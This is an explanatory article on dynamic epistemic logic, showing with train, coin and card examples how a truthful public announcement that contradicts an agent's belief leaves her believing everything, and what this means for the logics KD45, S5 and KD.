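# How a true public announcement can make a mistaken agent believe everything in dynamic epistemic logic

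## Belief as a set of possible worlds, and announcements that remove worlds

Dynamic epistemic logic is a branch of formal logic that describes how agents' knowledge and beliefs change when they receive information. An agent can be a person or a process in a computer network. The field grew out of epistemic logic, which describes what agents know or believe at a single moment, and adds operations that turn the description of one moment into a description of the next. The oldest and simplest of these operations is the truthful public announcement, in which all agents hear the same true statement at once. Logicians designed it for knowledge, where it works well. For belief, it fails in one kind of case, when an agent already believes the opposite of what she hears. She then ends up believing every statement.

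### Worlds, arrows and belief

The central idea comes from Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) treats as the founding text of the subject. Hintikka represents an agent's state of mind as the set of all the ways things could be, as far as she can tell. She believes a statement when it is true in every one of them.

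Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and Anne has not looked. Let h stand for the basic fact "the coin shows heads". There are two possible worlds to consider, a heads world where h is true and a tails world where h is false. Logicians record such a situation in a Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke. It has these parts:

- a non-empty set W of possible worlds;
- for each agent a, a relation Rₐ between worlds, which one can picture as arrows;
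- a valuation V, which records in which worlds each basic fact holds.

An arrow for Anne from world w to world v means that she would consider v possible if w were the actual world. The worlds her arrows lead to from w are called accessible to her from w, and Rₐ(w) is the set of them. Only one world in the model is the actual one, but the others have arrows too, because the model must also specify what Anne would believe if things were otherwise and what other agents believe about her beliefs.

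Truth is always truth at a world. A basic fact is true at w if the valuation lists it there. The negation ¬φ is true at w if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true at w if both parts are. For belief the clause is:

Bₐφ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world in Rₐ(w).

With only one agent, we can drop the subscript and write Bφ. In Anne's case, each of the two worlds has an arrow to itself and one to the other. From the heads world she can reach a world where h is false, so Bh is false there. She can also reach a world where h is true, so B¬h is false too, and she is unsure whether the coin shows heads. The model also determines her beliefs about her own beliefs. Because ¬Bh holds in both worlds, B¬Bh does too, so Anne believes that she does not believe the coin shows heads.

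A second model has the same two worlds but fewer arrows. The coin shows tails, but Anne glimpsed it badly and feels sure it shows heads. The tails world's only arrow goes to the heads world, and the heads world's only arrow goes to itself. At the tails world, the actual world, Bh is true and h is false, so Anne has a false belief.

The belief clause requires φ to be true at every accessible world. If an agent has no outgoing arrows, no world is accessible, so the requirement is trivially met for every φ. She therefore believes everything, including the contradiction ⊥, and is in an inconsistent belief state, written B⊥. The definition of a Kripke model allows this, so ruling it out requires a condition on the arrows.

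### Which principles belief should obey

Epistemic logicians discuss such conditions by way of axioms, each of which corresponds to a property of the arrows. Five of them matter here.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Matching property of the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | An agent who believes an implication and its premise also believes its conclusion. | None: it holds in all Kripke models. |
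| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | An agent never believes both a statement and its negation. | Serial: every world has at least one outgoing arrow. |
| T | Bφ → φ | Whatever the agent believes is true. | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself. |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | An agent who believes something believes that she believes it. | Transitive: if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, one leads from u to w. |
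| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | An agent who does not believe something believes that she does not. | Euclidean: if arrows lead from u to v and from u to w, one leads from v to w. |

The match holds in both directions. For example, D holds at every world, whatever the facts at each one, exactly when every world has an outgoing arrow. If a world has an arrow to some world v, φ and ¬φ cannot both be true at v, so the agent cannot believe both. If a world has no outgoing arrow, she believes both, and D fails there.

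K holds in every Kripke model. So does the rule that agents know, or believe, every logical truth, which van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) list among the framework's basic properties in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*. Together, K and this rule make the agents perfect reasoners, who believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Since every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic, an agent who believes a single contradiction must believe everything.

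Axioms 4 and 5 give the agent full access to her own mind, and philosophers have disputed both. Timothy Williamson argues against 4 as a general principle of knowledge, and Hintikka rejected 5 for knowledge. The logics that most later work uses keep them anyway, and build on them as follows:

- S5, the standard logic of knowledge, has K, T, 4 and 5. (4 is redundant here, because it follows from the others.) Its arrows form an equivalence relation: they divide the worlds into groups, and an agent cannot distinguish the worlds within a group.
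- KD45, the standard logic of belief, has K, D, 4 and 5. Its arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean.
- K45 has only K, 4 and 5. It describes an introspective believer whose beliefs may be inconsistent.

S5 does not need D as a separate axiom, because every world in an S5 model has an arrow to itself and so has at least one outgoing arrow. An agent can know only truths, so what it knows is always consistent.

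T is too strong for belief, because people often believe false things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hintikka and the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) both take the failure of T to be what separates belief from knowledge. Logicians therefore drop T and keep D, which requires only that beliefs be consistent. Anne, with her bad glimpse, is wrong about the coin, but her beliefs are coherent enough to predict how she would bet. An agent who believed both heads and tails would have no coherent picture of the coin. The model of Anne's mistake shows that D can hold without T. Each world has exactly one outgoing arrow, so D holds, and the arrows are transitive and Euclidean, but T fails at the tails world.

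In KD45, Anne also believes that each of her beliefs is correct. To see why, take any world v that she considers possible. Applying the Euclidean property to the arrow from the actual world to v, used twice, gives an arrow from v to itself, so everything Anne believes at v is true at v. Since this holds at every world she considers possible, B(Bφ → φ) holds for every φ. Anne therefore cannot suspect her mistake about the coin or discover it by introspection, and any correction has to come from outside.

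### Announcing something true

A truthful public announcement is the simplest form of outside information. All agents receive it together, it is common knowledge that they do, and they accept it without question. Such complete trust is unrealistic in many everyday situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) notes, but it makes the update very simple because everyone discards every world in which the announcement is false.

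The notation [φ!]ψ means "after the truthful public announcement of φ, ψ is true". Its truth clause is:

The formula [φ!]ψ is true at w in M exactly when φ is false at w or ψ is true at w in the restricted model M|φ.

The restricted model M|φ keeps only the worlds of M where φ is true, along with their basic facts and every arrow between them. An announcement can therefore change what agents believe about the coin without changing the coin itself.

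The clause includes "either φ is false" because announcements must be truthful. Nobody can truthfully announce a falsehood, so at worlds where φ is false, [φ!]ψ is true by default, whatever ψ is. The formula is informative about the effects of announcing φ only at worlds where φ is true.

Return to Anne before she has seen anything, and let the coin in fact show heads. Someone lifts the cup and says "heads". The update deletes the tails world, and three of the four arrows go with it: the one from heads to tails, the one from tails to heads, and the one from tails to itself. What remains is the heads world with an arrow to itself. In that model h is true at the only world Anne considers possible, so she believes h. Back in the original model, therefore, the following was true at the heads world:

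h ∧ ¬(Bh ∨ B¬h) ∧ [h!]Bh

The coin showed heads, Anne had no opinion, and a truthful announcement of heads would make her believe it. Van Ditmarsch (2011) discusses the same case in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* and notes that the arrows form an equivalence relation both before and after the announcement, so the example also works for knowledge. If Bill is there too and equally unsure, deleting the tails world also removes his doubts. With only the heads world left, he also believes that Anne believes it, she believes that he believes that, and so on without end.

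### Reducing announcements to prior beliefs

One can also work out the effect of an announcement without building the restricted model. For this, public announcement logic has reduction axioms, equivalences that rewrite a statement about the situation after an announcement as a statement about the situation before it. Writing p for a basic fact, they are:

- facts: [φ!]p ↔ (φ → p)
- negation: [φ!]¬ψ ↔ (φ → ¬[φ!]ψ)
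- conjunction: [φ!](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([φ!]ψ ∧ [φ!]χ)
- belief: [φ!]Bₐψ ↔ (φ → Bₐ[φ!]ψ)

The axiom for facts holds because announcements don't change facts. The negation axiom needs the condition φ because both [φ!]ψ and [φ!]¬ψ are vacuously true at a world where φ is false.

Suppose φ is true at w, so it can be announced there. After the announcement, the worlds accessible to the agent from w are those that were accessible before and where φ was true. She then believes ψ if ψ holds, after the update, at each of these worlds. The belief axiom expresses this as a belief she has before the announcement, that ψ would hold after it. Worlds where φ is false don't affect this earlier belief, because [φ!]ψ is vacuously true at them.

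Applying these equivalences over and over pushes an announcement inwards through a formula until it stands directly in front of basic facts, where the axiom for facts eliminates it. Every formula with announcements is therefore equivalent to some formula without them, though the announcement-free version can be exponentially longer. For Anne the calculation takes two steps:

[h!]Bh ↔ (h → B[h!]h) ↔ (h → B(h → h))

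The belief axiom gives the first equivalence, and the axiom for facts gives the second. Since h → h is a logical truth, every agent believes it, so the last formula is true at every world of every model. The calculation did not use Anne's uncertainty, so [h!]Bh holds whatever the hearer believed beforehand. This is harmless if the hearer considered heads possible, but not if she had already ruled heads out.

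The axiom for facts does not hold for all statements. For example, "the coin shows heads and Anne does not believe it", a type of sentence that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, can be true. But once someone announces it to Anne, she believes the first half, which makes the second half false. A true announcement can become false in this way when it is about beliefs, but not when it only states a plain fact, such as which side of a coin is up.

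### Where the logic came from

Jan Plaza's *Logics of Public Communications* (1989), which became the standard citation for the subject, introduced the update that deletes worlds and the first version of the reduction axioms. Plaza wanted a formal treatment of puzzles such as Muddy Children, in which children use what the others say they know to work out whether their own foreheads are dirty. His agents have S5 knowledge and his communications are honest, so the paper does not deal with false beliefs. His basic formula, φ + ψ, is slightly stronger than [φ!]ψ because it requires φ to be true as well as ψ to be true in the restricted model.

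Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld independently developed a similar logic, published in 1997. They wanted to model what happens when agents take new information to be true, whether or not it is. In its now usual form, their update keeps all the worlds and deletes only the arrows that point to worlds where the announcement is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* suggests that theirs is more accurately a logic of belief than of knowledge. When the announcement is true, their update and the one that removes worlds lead to the same beliefs. Van Ditmarsch cites a proof that no formula of the language distinguishes the resulting models. *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators* (2026) still defines both updates, calling the arrow-deleting one "believed public announcement".

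In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki generalised the approach to events that different agents perceive differently, such as one player secretly looking at another's card. They represent the event by its own model, with arrows for what each agent thinks may be happening. A public announcement is the special case where the model contains a single event, which every agent recognises.

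Whether a public announcement deletes worlds or arrows, it never adds any. After a true announcement of φ, the worlds accessible to an agent from w are exactly the members of Rₐ(w) where φ was true. A series of announcements cannot add any either, because announcing φ and then ψ has the same effect as the single announcement φ ∧ [φ!]ψ. So if Anne's arrows do not reach a world from w at the start, no series of true announcements will make them reach it from w.

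## How a true correction leaves an agent believing everything

Ann is waiting for a train. She believes that it leaves from platform 1 at noon. She is right about the time and wrong about the platform. Let p stand for "the train leaves from platform 1" and q for "the train leaves at noon". Each can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds, pq, p¬q, ¬pq and ¬p¬q, each named for what holds in it. The actual world is ¬pq. Ann has exactly one arrow from each world, and it leads to pq.

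At the actual world, Ann considers only pq possible. Both p and q are true at pq, so Bp and Bq hold at the actual world. She is right about q but wrong about p. The arrow from pq leads back to pq, so she also believes that she has these beliefs.

The model meets all three conditions of KD45:

- Serial: every world has an outgoing arrow.
- Transitive: if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, then v and w are both pq, and u does have an arrow to pq.
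- Euclidean: if arrows lead from u to v and from u to w, then v and w are again both pq, which has an arrow to itself.

By the usual standard, Ann is a rational believer who is wrong about one thing. Van Ditmarsch works through the same mistake with only two worlds, one for p and one for ¬p. The additional worlds here let us follow what happens to a belief that was right all along.

Now a loudspeaker announces that the train does not leave from platform 1. This is true, so the update can go ahead. It deletes the two worlds where ¬p is false, pq and p¬q. All four of Ann's arrows led to pq, so they disappear with it. The worlds ¬pq and ¬p¬q remain, with no arrows. Ann has no accessible worlds left, so she is in the inconsistent belief state B⊥ and believes every statement.

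| Statement | True at the actual world | Ann believes it before | Ann believes it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: platform 1 | no | yes | yes |
| ¬p: not platform 1 | yes | no | yes |
| q: noon | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬q: not noon | no | no | yes |

The updated model is still transitive and Euclidean, because both conditions concern only arrows that exist. It is no longer serial, so it is a K45 model rather than a KD45 model.

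### The general law

The same thing happens to every agent who hears a true denial of something she believes. For any formula φ whatever,

Bφ → [¬φ!]B⊥.

*Some Truths Are Best Left Unsaid*, by Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, derives this law from the reduction axioms. The full derivation follows.

1. [¬φ!]B⊥ ↔ (¬φ → B[¬φ!]⊥). This is the reduction axiom for belief, with ¬φ as the announcement and ⊥ as the thing believed afterwards.
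2. [¬φ!]⊥ ↔ φ. A contradiction can hold "after" an announcement only by default, and that happens exactly where ¬φ is false.
3. [¬φ!]B⊥ ↔ (¬φ → Bφ). This puts φ in place of [¬φ!]⊥ in line 1, which is legitimate because line 2 holds at every world.
4. Bφ → (¬φ → Bφ). This is ordinary propositional logic.
5. Bφ → [¬φ!]B⊥, from lines 3 and 4.

Line 2 also follows from the axioms alone. Take ⊥ to be r ∧ ¬r for some basic fact r. The conjunction axiom splits [¬φ!](r ∧ ¬r) into [¬φ!]r and [¬φ!]¬r. The axiom for facts turns the first into ¬φ → r. The negation axiom and then the axiom for facts turn the second into ¬φ → ¬(¬φ → r). If ¬φ is true, the two formulas together imply both r and ¬r, which is impossible. If ¬φ is false, both hold trivially. So their conjunction is true exactly when φ is.

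The law holds in every Kripke model, since its derivation never uses D, 4 or 5. At worlds where φ is true, ¬φ cannot be truthfully announced, so [¬φ!]B⊥ is true by default and the law has an effect only on false beliefs. It holds for every formula φ, and Balbiani and colleagues contrast it with [φ!]Bφ, "after the announcement of φ the agent believes φ", which holds for basic facts but fails for some formulas, the standard example being Moore's sentence. A true announcement therefore always leaves an agent inconsistent if she believed its negation, even though it does not always make her believe what was announced.

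Because φ can be any formula, the mistake can also be about another agent's beliefs. Cignarale and Kuznets (2023), in *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, give an example based on a well-known puzzle. Agents a and b each hear a natural number in private, and both know that the two numbers are consecutive. Agent a has 1 and b has 2. But a learned at school that the natural numbers start at 1, while b learned that they start at 0, and each believes the other uses the same definition.

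Agent a reasons that b must have 2, since 0 is not available, and truthfully announces, "I know your number." Agent b thinks a has 1 or 3. If he has 1, she expects him to hesitate between 0 and 2, and if he has 3, between 2 and 4. She therefore believes that he does not know her number. His true announcement contradicts this belief, so the law applies.

A person in b's place would wonder whether a counts from 1. That guess explains the announcement and lets her infer that a has 1, since with 3 he would still have hesitated. Standard dynamic epistemic logic does not model this reasoning, and b's beliefs become inconsistent. Cignarale and Kuznets add that in fault-tolerant computing, such a state is usually taken to mean that b must regard herself or a as "fully byzantine", that is, so faulty that nothing the agent reports can be relied on. On that reading, b can no longer solve the puzzle.

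### What Ann has lost

A correction should, most obviously, remove the error, but this one has not. Ann still falsely believes p after the announcement, and she now also holds the true belief ¬p.

Fan (2020) proves in *Notes on neighborhood semantics for logics of unknown truths and false beliefs* that [Wp]Wp is a theorem. Here Wp means "the agent is wrong about p", that is, Bp ∧ ¬p, and the brackets again stand for a truthful public announcement. So an agent who is truthfully told "you are wrong about p" is still wrong about p afterwards. The proof reduces the theorem to Wp → W(Wp → p). If Wp is true, the agent believes p, so she also believes the weaker statement Wp → p. That statement is false, because Wp is true and p is not, so she is wrong about it.

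Fan works with neighbourhood models, which are more general than Kripke models. They list directly which sets of worlds an agent believes the actual world to be in, and Fan assumes only that an agent who believes something also believes anything weaker. In this theorem, the agent believes p, and the announcement leaves only worlds where p is false. The update therefore reduces the set of p-worlds to the empty set. She now believes the empty set, which is the contradiction, and so she believes everything, since every proposition is weaker than a contradiction. In Ann's model, announcing Wp deletes the same two worlds as announcing ¬p.

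The announcement also damages Ann's beliefs about the time of the train, which the loudspeaker never mentioned. Ann had been right about q, and an observer who knew her beliefs could have predicted that she would be at the station before noon. Now she believes both q and ¬q, and also that the train leaves at midnight and that there is no train. Because she believes every statement, knowing that she believes a particular one no longer helps anyone predict what she will do.

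Further announcements cannot repair this, because the inconsistent state is permanent:

B⊥ → [ψ!]B⊥, for every ψ.

The belief axiom and line 2 of the proof above, with ψ in place of ¬φ, give [ψ!]B⊥ ↔ (ψ → B¬ψ). An agent in the state B⊥ believes everything, including ¬ψ, so the right-hand side is true. In the model, Ann has no arrows and truthful announcements never add any, so announcing q to her or repeating ¬p leaves her believing everything.

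No series of true announcements, however carefully phrased, could have taken Ann from her original state of believing p to consistently believing ¬p. If an announced formula is true at pq, that world survives with its arrow, and her beliefs about the train stay the same, including the false one. If the formula is false at pq, that world disappears and she believes everything.

A natural way to correct someone gently is to say that the train *might* not leave from platform 1. The hearer then gives up her belief in p without adopting ¬p. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) point out in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that the standard framework cannot model this response. It models the gain of beliefs well, by eliminating possibilities, but in it agents cannot give up a belief about a plain fact. The same limitation affects the framework of Baltag, Moss and Solecki, which generalizes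 public announcements.

The inconsistency, however, is confined to Ann's beliefs. Van Ditmarsch notes in passing that although her arrows are gone, the logic itself remains consistent. No world in any Kripke model makes ⊥ true. At the actual world, p is still false. Bp and B¬p are both true there, but belief does not obey axiom T, so "Ann believes p and ¬p" does not imply "p and ¬p".

The announcement does not cause this problem for every traveller. Suppose a second traveller, Bob, starts with no idea about the platform or the time, so that from every world his arrows lead to all four. After the announcement, his arrows lead from each of the two remaining worlds to both of them. Bob now believes that the train does not leave from platform 1 and is still unsure about noon, as he should be. He also believes, correctly, that Ann believes everything, because she has no arrows from either of the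 worlds he considers possible.

### Why an S5 agent is immune

The law also holds for knowledge, but there it is harmless. In an S5 model every world has an arrow to itself. If ¬φ is true at the actual world, the agent considers that world possible, so she does not know φ. She therefore can never know φ when ¬φ is truthfully announced. No other truthful announcement can leave her without arrows either, because the actual world remains in the model, along with its arrow to itself.

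Seriality gives no such protection, because it guarantees an arrow to some world, and the update may delete that world. Jan van Eijck traces the difference to the logical form of the conditions. Reflexivity, transitivity and the Euclidean property are rules about which arrows must exist among the existing worlds, so they still hold when worlds are removed, whereas seriality requires that a suitable world exist.

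A more cautious Ann knows that the train leaves at noon but is unsure about the platform. From the actual world, she has arrows to pq and to ¬pq. The loudspeaker's announcement deletes pq and leaves only the arrow to ¬pq, so she now believes ¬p and still believes q. At the actual world, the original Ann differs only in lacking the arrow from ¬pq to itself, so the same announcement leaves her believing everything. An S5 agent avoids this because she never has false beliefs to correct, though she can still learn from announcements.

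### Lies, and where false beliefs come from

Truthful announcements could not have caused Ann's false belief, because they turn S5 models into S5 models. An agent who starts with knowledge and hears only truths never forms a false belief. In the train example, as in the puzzle about consecutive numbers, the mistake is already in the starting model.

Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's update, which keeps all the worlds and deletes the arrows to those where the announcement is false, can produce the agent's mistake. In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) write [φ]ψ, without the exclamation mark, for "after the believed announcement of φ, ψ is true". Here φ may be false at the actual world, in which case the announcement is a lie. Ordinarily a liar must believe the opposite of what she says and intend to deceive, but in this logic the speaker is an outsider who is not in the model, and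 only the truth of the announcement matters.

Deleting worlds could not do this job, because it would remove the actual world, where the lie is false.

Suppose instead that Ann knows nothing about the train. Her arrows lead from each of the four worlds to all four, so there are sixteen. Someone tells her, "It leaves from platform 1 at noon." This announcement is p ∧ q, and it is false at the actual world. The update deletes the twelve arrows that lead to the three worlds where p ∧ q is false. Four arrows remain, one from each world, and all of them lead to pq. This is the same model as the one in which Ann was waiting for her train, and it does not record that her belief about the platform came from a lie. Van Ditmarsch shows that, in general, an agent who hears a lie believes afterwards exactly what she would believe if she had heard the same words as a truth.

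The next announcement is ¬p, which is true. The update deletes every arrow to a world where p is true, which removes all four remaining arrows. The model still contains every world, including the two where ¬p is true, but Ann has no arrows to any of them. She therefore believes everything, just as she did when the loudspeaker's announcement deleted worlds.

The reduction axiom for belief now has a slightly different form, [φ]Bψ ↔ B(φ → [φ]ψ), with no condition that φ be true. Put ¬φ for the announcement and ⊥ for ψ. The right-hand side becomes B(¬φ → [¬φ]⊥). A believed announcement is always possible, so [¬φ]⊥ is never true, and ¬φ → [¬φ]⊥ amounts to φ. The result is

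[¬φ]B⊥ ↔ Bφ.

A believed announcement of ¬φ therefore makes an agent inconsistent exactly when she believes φ, whether φ is true or false. This means that S5 agents are no longer immune. If cautious Ann knows that the train leaves at noon and hears someone lie that it does not, she too ends up believing everything.

An announcement can make even an agent with no opinion about p believe everything. Suppose she is told that she believes p (Bp). By introspection she is certain that she does not, so Bp is false at every world she considers possible, and the announcement removes all her arrows. Ågotnes and colleagues note that she then believes everything, including p, so the false announcement has become true. They call such announcements "true lies", but find this one of little interest because it becomes true only by making her beliefs inconsistent.

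The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* attributes the problem to the agents' complete trust, under both kinds of update. Its example is the announcement of a contradiction, after which every agent believes everything. For updates that delete worlds, this is only vacuously true, because nobody can truthfully announce a contradiction. Ann's case is better evidence because the loudspeaker's announcement was true.

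An agent who believes two contradictory announcements ends up believing everything, whichever of them was the lie. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, consider a card player, Anne, who does not know whether her opponent Cath holds clubs. Cath says that she does and then says that she does not. If Cath holds clubs, the second statement is the lie, and if not, the first is. Either way Anne has no arrows left. This sequence could not occur if announcements had to be truthful, since only one of the statements can be true. Their work was inspired by Coup, a game in which players routinely lie about their cards and can challenge one another to show them. They remark that someone who hears both statements across the table does not go crazy but concludes that her opponent is lying.

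In the film *The Invention of Lying*, which van Ditmarsch uses as an illustration, the hero announces a fact, then its negation, then the fact again, and his listeners believe whatever he said last. Believed announcements cannot model this. Listeners in the logic accept the first announcement, but the second removes all their remaining arrows, so they believe everything, and the third cannot restore any arrows.

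## When consistency is lost, and why an axiom cannot prevent it

Ann's model met all three conditions of KD45 before the announcement but only two afterwards. A class of models is closed under announcements if updating any model in the class with a formula true somewhere in that model yields another model in the class. The class of KD45 models is not closed. Proietti, Velázquez-Quesada and Yuste-Ginel (2023), in *An Abstract Look at Awareness Models and Their Dynamics*, treat the general version of this difficulty, which they call the closure problem. They value closure results for showing under what constraints an action can take place at all and for opening a direct way to reduction axioms.

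### Properties that survive the deletion of worlds

Van Eijck's distinction implies that deleting worlds can break seriality but not reflexivity, transitivity or the Euclidean property. According to Balbiani and colleagues, symmetry and linearity also survive.

Confluence, like seriality, can be lost after a true announcement. It requires that if arrows lead from u to v and from u to w, then v and w both have arrows to some common world. Suppose every world has an arrow to itself, x also has arrows to y, y′ and z, and y and y′ also have arrows to z. This model is transitive, and it is confluent because every world has an arrow to z. A true announcement that is false only at z removes z, so y and y′ no longer have arrows to a common world.

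Confluence matters because Wolfgang Lenzen has defended S4.2, a logic with axioms T and 4 and confluent arrows, as a logic of knowledge. Its agents, like those of S5, never become inconsistent, but an announcement can destroy the confluence of an S4.2 model, so that it is no longer a model of S4.2.

Updates that delete only arrows preserve fewer properties:

| Property | Survives deletion of worlds | Survives deletion of arrows only |
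|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | yes | no |
| Symmetric | yes | no |
| Transitive | yes | yes |
| Euclidean | yes | yes |
| Serial | no | no |
| Confluent | no | no |
| Dense (an arrow from u to v implies a two-step route from u to v) | no | no |

S5 and K45 are therefore closed under truthful announcements, but KD45 is not. Under believed announcements, which may be false, only K45 remains closed. *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) traces an effect of repetition to this difference. Take the sentence "either p is true and the agent is unsure about p, or she believes everything". Suppose it is true and the agent is consistent. When she hears it, she comes to believe p, so she is no longer unsure and the sentence is false. When she hears it again, it is false at every world she considers possible, so she loses all her arrows. She now believes everything, so the sentence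 is true again and stays true however often it is repeated.

### How the consistency axiom makes every belief true

Axiom D matches seriality, but making it an axiom of the dynamic logic does not guarantee that beliefs stay consistent after an announcement. The usual way to build the dynamic logic is to combine the axioms for belief with the reduction axioms and a rule called necessitation for announcements, by which [ψ!]χ is a theorem whenever χ is. The rule relies on theorems holding in every model, including the updated one. This method gives the right logic for arbitrary Kripke models, for reflexive models and for S5.

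This fails for KD, the logic with only axioms K and D. Balbiani and colleagues prove that the resulting system has Bφ → φ as a theorem. The proof is as follows.

1. ¬B⊥. Let ⊤ be any logical truth. Axiom D gives B⊤ → ¬B¬⊤. Every agent believes ⊤, and ¬⊤ is equivalent to ⊥.
2. [¬φ!]¬B⊥. This is necessitation applied to line 1, with ¬φ as the announcement.
3. Bφ → [¬φ!]B⊥. This is the law about true denials of a belief, which the reduction axioms yield without any help from D.
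4. Bφ → [¬φ!]⊥. If Bφ holds, then by lines 2 and 3 both ¬B⊥ and B⊥ hold after the announcement. So does their conjunction, which is a contradiction.
5. [¬φ!]⊥ ↔ φ, a step in the derivation of the same law.
6. Bφ → φ, from lines 4 and 5.

Line 6 is axiom T. Suppose an agent believes φ and is wrong. Then someone can truthfully announce ¬φ. By line 3 her beliefs will be inconsistent afterwards, but by line 2 they will be consistent. This is a contradiction, so φ must be true. If beliefs are guaranteed to stay consistent after every truthful announcement, then no belief can be false.

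Balbiani and colleagues conclude that the system built on KD has exactly the same theorems as the one built on K and T. Adding axioms 4 and 5 to KD gives KD45, the standard logic of belief, and the system built on KD45 is S5, the standard logic of knowledge.

The same result follows from the models alone, without any proof system. Suppose that a collection of worlds and arrows must stay serial whichever worlds an announcement deletes. Some announcement might leave a single world w, and then the only arrow w can have is one to itself. Any world could be the one left, so every world needs an arrow to itself, which is the property that matches T. Similarly, if the arrows of S4.2 must stay confluent under every deletion, then any two worlds accessible from a third must have an arrow between them in at least one direction. This is the linearity condition of S4.3, a stronger logic that Lenzen has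 also proposed for knowledge.

We can use Ann's model, with p for φ, to find the faulty step. Lines 1 and 3 are true at all four of her worlds, line 1 because each world has an arrow to pq. Line 2 is false at the actual world, where the announcement of ¬p leaves her believing everything. The faulty step is therefore necessitation, which led from a formula that holds in every serial model to one that does not. The rule relies on the updated model belonging to the same class as the original, but updating a serial model can produce one that is not serial.

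### What it costs to give up necessitation

One way to avoid the contradiction is to drop the consistency axiom D and use K45. But the logic then no longer rules out inconsistent beliefs, even for agents who have heard no announcement.

The alternative is to keep D and drop necessitation. The rule of replacement must then go too, because it allows one to exchange provably equivalent formulas even after an announcement, which restores necessitation. If χ is a theorem, it is equivalent to ⊤, so replacement makes [ψ!]χ equivalent to [ψ!]⊤, which is provable from the reduction axioms. Ann's case is a counterexample to replacement. In serial models, ¬B⊥ and ⊤ are equivalent because both are true everywhere. Yet at the actual world, "after the announcement of ¬p, ⊤" is true and "after the announcement of ¬p, ¬B⊥" is false.

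Balbiani and colleagues accept that one can abandon necessitation but advise against it, because in many cases the logic with announcements can then no longer be a conservative extension of the original. A conservative extension proves nothing new in the original vocabulary. The collapse of KD violates this condition, since Bφ → φ mentions no announcement.

For KD, however, the objection seems too strong. One can restrict necessitation and replacement to theorems whose proofs do not use D. The reduction axioms hold in all Kripke models, so they still translate every formula into one without announcements, and the original is a theorem exactly when KD proves the translation. No new formulas without announcements become provable. One can still prove that Ann's beliefs are consistent now, but the proof does not carry over to her beliefs after she has heard an announcement.

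Neither way out helps Ann, because the choice of axioms does not change which arrows the update deletes.

### Which announcements are safe

Since no axiom can make every announcement safe, the useful question is which ones are. Stating the answer requires one addition to the language, the universal modality ∀. The formula ∀χ is true at a world when χ is true at every world of the model, whether or not any agent considers it possible. Someone can truthfully announce ψ, and the updated model will be serial, exactly when

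ψ ∧ ∀(ψ → every agent considers ψ possible),

where "agent a considers ψ possible" abbreviates ¬Bₐ¬ψ. Each surviving world needs, for each agent, an arrow to another survivor or to itself, and the formula requires precisely that.

In Ann's model all arrows lead to pq, so the test is whether the announcement is true at pq. Each of the following announcements is true at the actual world, ¬pq.

| Announcement | Surviving worlds | Safe? | Ann afterwards |
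|---|---|---|---|
| q: the train leaves at noon | pq, ¬pq | yes | still believes p and q |
| ¬p: it does not leave from platform 1 | ¬pq, ¬p¬q | no | believes everything |
| ¬(p ∧ q): it does not leave from platform 1 at noon | p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | no | believes everything |

Cautious Ann, like any S5 agent, passes the test for every true announcement.

For a single agent with KD45 beliefs, the condition for staying consistent simplifies to ψ ∧ ¬B¬ψ, meaning that the announcement ψ is true and she considers it possible. This condition is sufficient when the model contains only the actual world and the worlds accessible from it. If ψ is true at some accessible world v, the actual world has an arrow to v, and the Euclidean property gives every accessible world one too. Every world that remains after the announcement therefore keeps an arrow. If ψ is true at no accessible world, the actual world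 loses all its arrows. A true announcement thus makes a single KD45 agent inconsistent if and only if she already believes its negation. In the logic KD4, which lacks the Euclidean property, the condition also requires her to believe that if ψ is true, she considers it possible.

The simple condition is also correct for Ann. At the actual world she believes p, so she does not consider ¬p possible, and announcing ¬p is unsafe. She considers q possible, so announcing q is safe.

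Balbiani and colleagues show that the restriction to accessible worlds matters. In a model with three worlds, 0, 1 and 2, suppose one arrow goes from 0 to itself, one from 1 to 2 and one from 2 to itself, and the announced fact is true only at 0 and 1. If 0 is the actual world, the agent considers the fact possible, and her beliefs are as consistent after the announcement as before. The updated model as a whole is not serial, because world 1 has lost its only arrow. This does not affect the truth at world 0 of any formula built only from facts, connectives and belief, because no chain of arrows leads from world 0 to world 1.

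### When the false belief is about another person

With several agents, an announcement can make someone believe everything even if she has no false belief about the plain facts. Guillaume Aucher published the general safety condition in *Consistency preservation and crazy formulas in BMS* (2008), before Balbiani and colleagues, who note that theirs is the same. (BMS stands for Baltag, Moss and Solecki.) In Aucher's example, two people, here called Carol and Dan, are in a room with a coin lying heads up in a closed box. Dan secretly looks. Carol is unsure about the coin and still believes that Dan is unsure too.

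Now someone announces publicly, "Dan believes that the coin shows heads." This is true at the actual world and false at both worlds Carol considers possible, so only the actual world survives. Dan keeps his arrow from that world to itself, and Carol has no arrows left.

Announcing "heads" first would have avoided this. Carol's heads world would have survived, with arrows for both people, and she would have come to believe that the coin shows heads and that Dan believes so too. The announcement about Dan would then have been true at every remaining world, so it would have changed nothing. The order of two true announcements can therefore determine whether a listener's beliefs stay consistent. *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators* uses a similar pair, p and "the agent believes p", to show that announcements do not commute in general.

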